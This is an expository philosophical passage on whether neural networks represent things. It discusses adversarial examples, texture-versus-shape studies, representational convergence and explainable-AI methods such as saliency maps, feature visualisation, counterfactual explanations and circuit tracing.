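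Cappelen and Dever's rule of maximising the interpreter's knowledge supports calling the failure a misrepresentation. The rule favours a theory on which content eventually follows a large and lasting change in what the detector responds to, because drivers would then learn more from it. But one or a few stickered signs give no reason to change the content, since drivers who take the blink to mean "stop sign" still learn about stop signs at all the other junctions.

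The rule can also imply that an output has no content. In *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, Kim (2024) applies Cappelen and Dever's theory, which builds on a principle of Timothy Williamson's, to language models, with GPT-4 as the main example, and concludes that their outputs do not currently mean anything. If that is right, one can accept a theory of content without finding content in every useful system. StopSignDetector is a better candidate for having content than GPT-4, because its training tied one output to one kind of thing.

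### Could the two views merge?

Cappelen and Dever conjecture that the evidence view, once worked out in detail, will merge with the view that the output has content. They do not claim to have refuted the evidence view. Their conjecture is plausible because a blink is evidence of too many things, including a stop sign, a red octagon, a junction and a working battery. Anyone who calls it evidence of a stop sign in particular has to explain why that correlation matters more than the others, over what range of roads it must hold, and which failures are exceptions. The natural answers are based on the device's training, its purpose and what drivers want to know, and theories of content are based on the same things.

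Computational reliabilism, which Grote and colleagues discuss, is the closest thing to a fully developed evidence view. It began as an account of when people may trust computer simulations, and its supporters now apply it to machine learning in medicine. On this account, a user may trust a model that has a history of producing correct outputs, even if nobody understands its inner workings. Supporters look for formal checks, good test results, stable performance under varied conditions, a record of successful use, and endorsement by relevant experts.

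The phrase "correct outputs" seems to reintroduce content. A supporter can reply that a correct blink is just one that occurs when there is a stop sign. But the same blinks would score differently against red octagons, so someone has to choose the standard. For a car, the driver's needs explain the choice. That brings the evidence view very close to Cappelen and Dever's knowledge rule and to Egan's idea that the content is a gloss that suits our interests.

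It is less likely to merge with theories that treat history as essential, such as Millikan's and Neander's. These theories deny content to a network whose weights arose by chance, however good its blinks are as evidence. A record of successful use could reduce the disagreement but not remove it, because the blinks would already be good evidence on the network's first day on the road, before it had such a record.

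Baker and colleagues suggest that the views might also remain separate because different notions of representation suit different research projects. For this reason, they hold that demanding notions are not necessarily more correct than permissive ones. Error rates are enough for someone who only wants to know how far to trust a blink. An engineer who wants to repair the detector also needs to know which responses count as errors, and can't tell from a table of correlations whether a network that doesn't blink at a stop sign with stickers on it needs fixing.

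## Do networks rely on the same features as people?

An engineer who wants to repair StopSignDetector needs to know what property S is. It might be something drivers also look for, such as a red octagon, or something no driver has ever noticed. Freiesleben distinguishes four kinds of feature that a classifier can use. The example is a network that tells sweaters from shoes, but the same division applies to stop signs.

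| Kind of feature | Sweaters and shoes | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the class | The shape of the object | A red octagon with the word "STOP" |
| Predicts the class, and people use it | Pleats or shoelaces | A white line across the road at a junction |
| Predicts the class, but people don't use it | A fine texture typical of sweaters | A faint grain that reflective sheeting might leave in photographs |
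| Accident of the dataset | Certain colours or backgrounds | A grey sky, if someone took all the stop-sign photographs on cloudy days |

Networks can't be relying only on accidents of the dataset. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would fail if the network had learned nothing of general use. Networks also use some features that people use, such as the colours of fire engines. Predictive features that people don't use are the hardest to study, because nobody knows what to look for. Freiesleben suspects that they far outnumber the features people do use.

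### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a way to test for such features without naming them. They count as a feature any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Let the label y be +1 for a stop sign and −1 for anything else. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that for some ρ above zero

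E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the most damaging change δ that an attacker may make. For some γ above zero,

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over all permitted changes. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and not the second.

Suppose that photographs of stop signs differ from those of other signs in two ways. Redness averages 0.2 for stop signs and −0.2 for other signs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A faint pixel pattern averages 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of only 0.005. If both follow a bell curve, redness alone gives the right answer for about 84% of pictures, and the pattern alone for about 98%. If they also vary independently, the most accurate way to combine them is to divide each average by the square of its standard deviation and use the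 results as weights:

score = 5 × redness + 400 × pattern

A typical stop sign has a redness of 0.2 and a pattern value of 0.01, so it scores 5 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.01 = 5. If an attacker lowers both values by 0.02, the score becomes 5 × 0.18 − 400 × 0.01 = −3.1, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. The change hardly affects redness but reverses the pattern, from 0.01 to −0.01. Relying mostly on the pattern is still the right strategy for a network trained only to be accurate.

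To find out whether real perturbations exploit features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took a training picture, for example of a dog, and chose another class, for example "cat".
3. They computed a small perturbation that made the classifier answer "cat".
4. They saved the altered picture, which still looked like a dog, under the label "cat".
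5. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random, so the features people could see in a picture were almost unrelated to its label. In another, they chose it by a fixed rule, so that all dogs might be labeled "cat". Visible features then predicted the right label in training but predicted the wrong one in the test. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet.

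| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned only visible features would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network had never been trained on a normal cat picture labelled "cat", yet it recognised ordinary cats far more often than chance. So the perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in unaltered pictures of cats.

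Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, starting with a network that adversarial training had made robust. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until the robust network's last inner layer responded to it almost as it did to the training picture. The resulting pictures contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way did well on normal test pictures and also resisted perturbations. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training pictures as well as the training method.

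This could also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both would have learned the same faint features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures and found that the original network's perturbations most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from those pictures.

If this is right, a perturbation that turns off StopSignDetector's light may remove real evidence of a stop sign, even though people would never notice it was gone. Freiesleben objects that such a network still gives features the wrong relative importance, because a panda's shape should determine how it is classified even if its fur has a texture typical of gibbons. But the redness example shows that giving a faint feature heavy weight can be correct for ordinary pictures. It becomes a mistake only when someone can tamper with the feature.

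### Challenges to this reading

Not every perturbation exploits a useful feature. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that useful non-robust features are one source of vulnerability. Gabriel Goh pointed out that when the new class is random, the perturbation can add a little visible evidence for it, and showed that a network can gain some accuracy from that evidence. His objection doesn't explain what Ilyas and colleagues found under the fixed rule, where the visible features favour the wrong class.

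*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more serious challenge. It compares robust and non-robust features across four ways of training a network, including self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels. Robust features were as useful as natural ones in all four. Non-robust features taken from classifiers trained on labels were largely useless under the self-supervised methods. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

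This result weakens the idea that any capable learner would find the faint features, although the original experiment still stands because those features did help a new network classify ordinary photographs. A network that learns without labels may not preserve a faint pattern whose main use is to predict a label. The paper also found that training only on robust features was not enough to make networks robust under every method, so vulnerability must have other causes too. Superposition, which Gorton and Lewis consider the main cause, is an obvious candidate because it concerns how a network stores features rather than which features the pictures contain.

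### Signal, noise or artefact

Non-robust features that predict the class are more than noise, but Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, warns against concluding that they must be real features of the things in the pictures. They could be artefacts, which carry information about the world but come partly from the instrument that records or processes it. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light source is and how bright it is, but the glowing discs it adds to the photo aren't in the scene.

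Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we approximate a sharp jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot is very useful for locating the jump, but misleading about the signal's value there.

Similarly, a network could learn to find stop signs by traces of how pictures are stored. Common image formats store small blocks of a picture as sums of waves, which leaves faint ripples beside sharp edges. The edge between a stop sign's red face and its white border might produce recognisable ripples. A network that relied on them could do very well until the manufacturer switched to a camera that stores pictures differently.

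Buckner doesn't assume that a feature is an artefact just because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking patterns in plumage that looks dull to us. A network might likewise be sensitive to something real that our eyes miss. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on our purposes. Lens flares are usually a defect, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* films.

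Buckner compares the problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet we expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties. But a network hasn't inherited this sense, and the properties it generalises from may work just as well. The sorted training photographs likewise fit both "stop sign" and property S, and we may prefer "stop sign" partly because of the kind of creatures we are.

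To tell artefacts from real features, Buckner recommends working out which design choices in a network produce which kinds of feature. Researchers should also check whether a feature appears under many different methods, as sociologists do when they ask the same question in several ways. The 2023 comparison of training methods is close to such a check, and the non-robust features did badly on it. To test the ripples, researchers would have to vary the camera, because networks trained by any method would find them in the same image files.

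Buckner's remaining test is whether we can change the world by changing the feature. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through a certain forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a shimmering pattern in his vision. The aura was a perfect indicator that he was in that forest, but taking medicine to prevent it would not have changed the trees. The test makes sense in a science that aims to control what it studies, but it is less useful for a detector, because erasing the red from a photograph doesn't change the sign either. For detection, a change to the sign should change the feature, and the ripples would pass that test. A network that relied on them could still be detecting stop signs, though in a way that depends on the camera.

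### Texture and shape

Researchers have also tested for features that people can easily see. The best-known claim is that networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made this claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used a computer program to give objects the texture of something else, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to networks. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the figure was 22.1%.

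Small patches of texture can be enough to classify many ImageNet pictures. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct label in its top five guesses for 70% of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The share of its choices that followed shape rather than texture rose to 81%. Since a network of the same design could learn to prefer either one, the preference for texture came from the training pictures.

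*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original finding. The altered pictures often kept pieces of the second object's outline along with its texture, and the texture covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A preference between two conflicting cues also doesn't show how much a network depends on either one in a normal picture.

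Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up smaller parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

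| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the squares of the finer grid were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well. This ResNet-50 seems to depend instead on small pieces of shape, such as an ear or the rim of a wheel. Modern training reduced this dependence, and CLIP's results were almost the same as people's. Most of the pictures were ones a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, so they may have been unusually easy.

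The features networks rely on also depend on the type of image. Networks trained on satellite images relied heavily on texture, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found further faults in the original test. People often couldn't tell what the textures in its pictures were meant to be, and their agreement on the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The test's score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

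Their replacement uses separate pictures for the two cues. Some show only the shape of objects such as clocks and hourglasses, and others show only the texture of things such as strawberries and brain coral. For each picture, the network gets 1 point if the correct label is its top answer, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's total score, compared with 0.77 on the old test. This shows that the network can use either cue when it appears alone, but not which one it would rely on if they conflicted.

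The simple contrast between texture and shape has therefore not held up. There is better evidence that older networks depend more than people do on small parts being intact, and that training can remove much of this difference. In a stop sign, these parts might be the octagon's 135-degree corners. A network that relied mostly on such corners would recognise nearly every stop sign, but it might also classify a heap of broken signs as a stop sign.

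### Are people swayed by the same perturbations?

If people ignore the faint features that networks use, perturbations made for networks shouldn't affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a stage to each of ten networks that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does, and then computed perturbations to fool all ten at once. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns. People then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

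A perturbation might lower people's accuracy just by making the picture harder to see. To check for this, the researchers also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down, which makes them about as hard to see but should no longer push people towards a particular answer. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, someone might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If people chose "dog" more often, the perturbation must have influenced their choice.

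Elsayed and colleagues conclude that perturbations that fool many networks also influence people who have little time to look. These perturbations were much stronger than the faintest ones that fool networks. They changed pixel values by 32 steps out of 255, which people could notice, but anyone with time to look could still tell what the picture showed.

In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues reported that perturbations influenced people even when they could look for longer and the changes were much smaller. For instance, when asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, people chose the one perturbed towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance. So people also respond to at least some of the evidence in these perturbations. But the effect on people is a slight bias in a forced choice, whereas the same kind of change can completely reverse a network's answer.

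People can also guess what a network will answer. In eight experiments with five sets of adversarial pictures, Zhou and Firestone (2018, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*) found that people could pick out the network's label from among alternatives, even for pictures that other researchers had described as unrecognisable to humans. According to Buckner, they suggest that networks judge what things look like in much the same way as people, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A driver can see that a pattern on a wall looks a bit like a stop sign without believing that it is one, whereas StopSignDetector has only one output for both judgements.

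The task may exaggerate the similarity. Choosing the best of a few labels is much easier than coming up with the network's answer. Someone shown a reddish blur might never think of a stop sign, but still find "stop sign" a better guess than "pineapple".

### Do networks converge on the same similarities?

Networks and people could also use different features and still agree about which things are alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that larger and better networks increasingly represent things in the same way because they are all approximating the same reality. As Landau and Keren explain, the evidence comes from comparing similarities. Suppose one network responds similarly to a stop sign and a no-entry sign, but very differently to a pedestrian. A second network is aligned with it if it shows the same pattern, even if the two have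 no units in common. Huh and colleagues found that alignment grew as networks improved, even between those trained on pictures and those trained on text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of this growth is a statistical artifact. When a network has many units compared with the number of test pictures, common measures show similarity even between unrelated sets of activations. Greater depth also inflates similarity, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

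To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that the picture of a stop sign might go with the caption for a dog, and measure the similarity again. They repeat this many times, searching through all the layers each time, and find a threshold τ that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. If s is the original score and 1 the highest possible, the corrected score is

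max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.30 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.25, the corrected score is only about 0.07.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with matching texts. Before correction, a standard measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with size.

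A different measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Chance would produce an overlap of about 1% (10 out of 1,023), however many units the networks have. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. More capable networks had more neighbours in common, but the distances between items did not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same distances between all items would also have the same neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) places different standards of agreement in one ordering. The Platonic claim concerns a standard at the top, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, a standard near the bottom.

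Landau and Keren object that even perfect agreement about similarities wouldn't show what any of the networks represents, because similarities can't solve the disjunction problem. For example, one network might represent stop signs and another red octagons, yet both would treat almost exactly the same photographs of ordinary roads as similar. They think researchers would also have to find out what the states do in each network and which later parts use them.

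Grindrod, a holist, compares meanings by their nearest neighbours, so the result that survived the correction is the one that matters for a view like this, though the grounding problem remains unsolved.

Most of these comparisons are between networks, which could all agree with one another and still differ from people. In 2025, Mahner and colleagues compared an image classifier with people by finding the dimensions that best explain which of three objects each picks as the odd one out. Many of the classifier's dimensions made sense to people, but they depended much more on visual properties such as colour and texture, while people relied more on what kind of thing an object is. A classifier might therefore put a stop sign close to a red plate, while a person would put it with a traffic light, even though both would recognise the sign in the street.

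### Concepts that people lack

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) offers the term "functional concept proxy" for what a network may have when it performs as if it had a concept. Such a proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in at least one task outside it. Boge thinks of a concept as something stable that can still change with experience and that combines with other concepts. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat may have concepts in this modest sense.

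StopSignDetector's output is a good candidate for the concept of a stop sign because it can serve the same purpose in sorting photographs of roads. But it doesn't help decide whether drivers must obey a stop sign in the back of a repair van.

Boge's definition is deliberately permissive. He accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because engineers built one in. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves. But he doesn't credit them with concepts, partly because one network that generated pictures of bedrooms sometimes added greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn to associate beds with such smudges, so Boge infers that the network had learned only which pixels go together. This argument is not very strong, because researchers improved the pictures by switching off the units responsible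 for the smudges, which suggests that the network could draw a bed without smudges.

If networks develop their own proxies, some of these may stand in for concepts that nobody has. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it, and researchers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on accidents of the data. Boge calls the opposite case the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network succeeds because it has found something general and important, but people have no concept for it and can't get an explanation from the network. Boge's main example is AlphaFold2, which in 2020 predicted the shapes of about two thirds of the proteins in a competition as accurately as experiments could measure them. Little in its design was new to specialists, and they could not learn from its success alone how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

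People may be able to learn some of these concepts. Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for ideas that were missing from human games. After four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these ideas, they became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. A study of four players can't show how many such ideas people could learn, but it suggests that human experts can learn some concepts they lack.

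A driver couldn't learn to recognise stop signs by a faint pattern in photographs just by studying examples, because nobody can see a change of one step in a pixel's value. A grandmaster, by contrast, can see every piece on the board and lacks only the idea that connects them. Buckner mentions augmented-reality headsets as one way people might come to see these faint patterns.

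## What can explanation methods add to an account of what a network represents?

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people they affect. *Making AI Intelligible* expresses doubt about much of this research, though the field seems an obvious place to look for what a network represents.

The book's main example is Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. SmartCredit, an imagined program that assesses applicants, scores her 550 out of 1,000, and the bank turns her down. When she asks why, the bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the calculation on the roughly 100,000 numbers that describe her. She points to a unit in the middle whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself. She then asks whether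 the problem was her low income, the late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can find each of these in the input but does not know how the network weighed them.

Cappelen and Dever claim that the explanation Lucie is asking for needs content. SmartCredit's output must be about her, or there is nothing to justify, and whatever justifies it must also have content, as "she paid late" is about payments. They also claim that nobody can find this content by inspecting the network's calculations, because it depends on outside factors such as the network's history. They add that people have always explained their own actions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their heads. Such knowledge is therefore unnecessary for explanation, and they are tempted to conclude that it is also irrelevant. If it is, studying a network's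 calculations will never reveal its reasons.

### Three kinds of reason

The first claim depends on what kind of reason Lucie wants. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on, and an explanatory reason is a fact that explains why they acted. In an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him. The betrayal is John's motivating reason. The fact that John knows about it explains the punch, but it isn't his motivating reason. Normative and motivating reasons can also differ. Child obesity may be a good reason to tax sugary drinks, even if politicians pass the tax because they own shares in bottled water.

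Suppose Lucie did pay late, but her score was low mainly because of her postcode. The late payments are a normative reason to refuse her, and the influence of the postcode is an explanatory reason for the score. SmartCredit may have no motives, but its closest equivalent to a motivating reason would be an internal state that represents something about Lucie and lowers her score.

Only this last kind clearly requires content inside the network. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge in a note that some philosophers take normative reasons to be plain facts, which don't represent anything. On that view, the late payments could justify the refusal even if no part of SmartCredit represented payments. But a bank that gave only normative reasons could defend a decision with facts that had played no part in it, and Lucie wants to know which facts led to the refusal.

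### Maps of the pixels that matter

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influence a network's output. The simplest kind uses the slopes that also show how to build an adversarial perturbation. If S is the stop-sign score and xᵢ is one pixel value, the map shows

∂S/∂xᵢ

for every pixel, so it is brightest where a small change would affect the score most. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, discards negative slopes as it works back through the network's layers. Another, Grad-CAM, uses the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map.

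Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on it should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation gave almost the same map of a bird however many layers were randomised.

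In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had led to the answer. They point out that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network, produces very similar images.

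*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the original tests depend on the pictures used. When a picture contains a single object, almost any map will highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and the plain slopes passed. Failing the original tests therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless, but those tests do show that a convincing map can be nearly independent of the network.

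Even a perfect saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. It can't show whether the network represents a stop sign or just a red octagon, because both occupy the same part of the picture. A map can still help decide between hypotheses that involve different parts of the picture. For example, if it highlights the road markings at a junction but not the sign, that suggests the network is responding to the markings. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, gives saliency maps a similarly modest role, as aids for finding the parts of a network that deserve closer study.

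### Pictures made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a unit, was one line of evidence for curve detectors. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these images were unrelated to what the units normally respond to.

They began with two units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation. Three further units then combine these signals:

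B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, which forces B to zero, so A has the same activation as the feather unit. During visualisation, E is 0, which forces C to zero, so A has the same activation as the doughnut unit. Anyone who relied on the visualisation would call A a doughnut detector, although in photographs it responds to feathers and not to doughnuts.

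The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like this, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. If a visualisation for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of other things matched the activations for cat photographs about as well as the visualisation did. The visualisation's similarity to cat photographs increased only in the last third.

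Visualisations also warrant caution because the input that gives a unit its highest activation puts little mathematical constraint on its activation for other inputs. Suppose two units both reach their maximum of 1 for a perfect front view of a stop sign. Their visualisations could be identical even if one unit drops to 0 when the word on the sign changes and the other stays at 0.9 for any red octagon.

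Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Unless someone already knows a lot about a unit, knowing exactly which inputs give it its highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee that they can predict whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the top or the bottom. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. The case for curve detectors still holds because it also rests on evidence from drawings, ordinary photographs and the weights.

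### The smallest change that would have mattered

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by giving the smallest change to the input that would have changed it. This requires no access to a network's insides. For example, Lucie might learn that the bank refused her application because she earns £30,000 and would have accepted it if she earned £45,000. She can then look for a better-paid job or check whether the bank has her income right.

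If x is the original input, f is the network and y′ is the desired output, the method looks for a new input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures the size of the change. An adversarial perturbation solves the same problem. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why one solution explains a decision and the other makes it more puzzling.

Wachter and colleagues thought the difference lay partly in how people measure distance, because good explanations change only a few things. Browne and Swift answer that changing a single pixel often fools an image classifier but explains nothing. They think the difference is that income means something to Lucie, while the redness of one pixel does not. They conclude that there can be no explanation without semantics, which is close to Cappelen and Dever's first claim, but they draw the opposite lesson about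 looking inside the network. If researchers knew what the inner units represented, they could explain that a network labelled a picture "building" because its hubcap unit had an activation of only 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car".

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples because they need not be misclassified. A classifier that never made mistakes would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 altered until it really was a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples. Loan applications can have both, as when an applicant discovers that she could trick the bank into giving her the loan by claiming to own two more pets.

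Closeness also matters more for counterfactuals. If a counterfactual changed more than necessary, including the applicant's gender, gender could seem to have affected the decision when it hadn't. Freiesleben adds that researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for pictures without first interpreting any inner units, so Browne and Swift's requirement may be too strict.

His distinction assumes that the altered input has a true label to compare the output with. So whether a sticker that turns off StopSignDetector's light produces an adversarial example depends on whether we count the light as an answer about stop signs. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, set this issue aside and compared the algorithms. They identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations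 and adversarial examples are equivalent, and calculated limits on how much their results can differ.

Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, tried to turn perturbations into explanations. They looked for an altered picture x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

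M is the margin by which the original class leads, and T is a target below zero, so the first term pushes the network towards a different answer. The last term keeps the change to the picture small, as in earlier methods. The new middle term penalises changes to the activations Cₗ in the network's inner layers. With this penalty, the perturbations were still invisible to people but fell mostly on the object, for example on a butterfly and not on the flowers around it. The brightest point of the resulting map lay on the right object 85.1% of the time in the best version, compared with 83.4% without the penalty. The improvement is small, and the map shows a location in the picture, as a saliency map does.

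Lucie's counterfactual is more informative because the bank has already given each input number a meaning. It shows that the number in the income field affected her score. It doesn't show that any part of SmartCredit represents income, since the network might combine that number with her postcode to estimate something bankers have no name for. A photograph has no named fields, but researchers can make changes that are easy to name, such as removing the letters from a sign or rounding off its corners, and measure how the output changes.

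### Tracing the steps to an output

None of these methods shows which inner steps led to an output. Circuit tracing, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced for language models, tries to do this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Researchers train an auxiliary network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to stand in for part of the model. It had 30 million features.
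2. They run a prompt and add correction terms for whatever the auxiliary network gets wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, then draw these contributions as a graph and delete the weak ones.
4. They label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group those with related meanings.
5. They suppress or activate some of the groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

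For example, given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly added "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely, and a shortcut alongside these two steps. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

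Lucie asked for this kind of explanation, one that showed how a meaningful output resulted from other meaningful considerations, but the bank told her that no individual part of the network meant anything. That may be true of SmartCredit, but the Dallas experiment is good evidence that it isn't true of every network. The swap is especially informative because, if the Texas features had represented only a loose association with cowboys and oil, replacing them with California features would have been unlikely to produce the right capital.

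The method often fails, however. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. The graph describes the auxiliary network, which may reach the model's answer in a different way. The researchers also carry out some of the checks in the last step in a way that guarantees agreement with the graph, so changes in the model's actual output are the most important evidence.

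The graphs can be hard for people to read, too. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model. Even after pruning, a typical graph had 310 nodes if it traced an image feature and 493 if it traced a text feature. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to group the nodes, and it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. People already knew what that step should be. It would be harder to check the groupings for a decision like Lucie's, where nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance.

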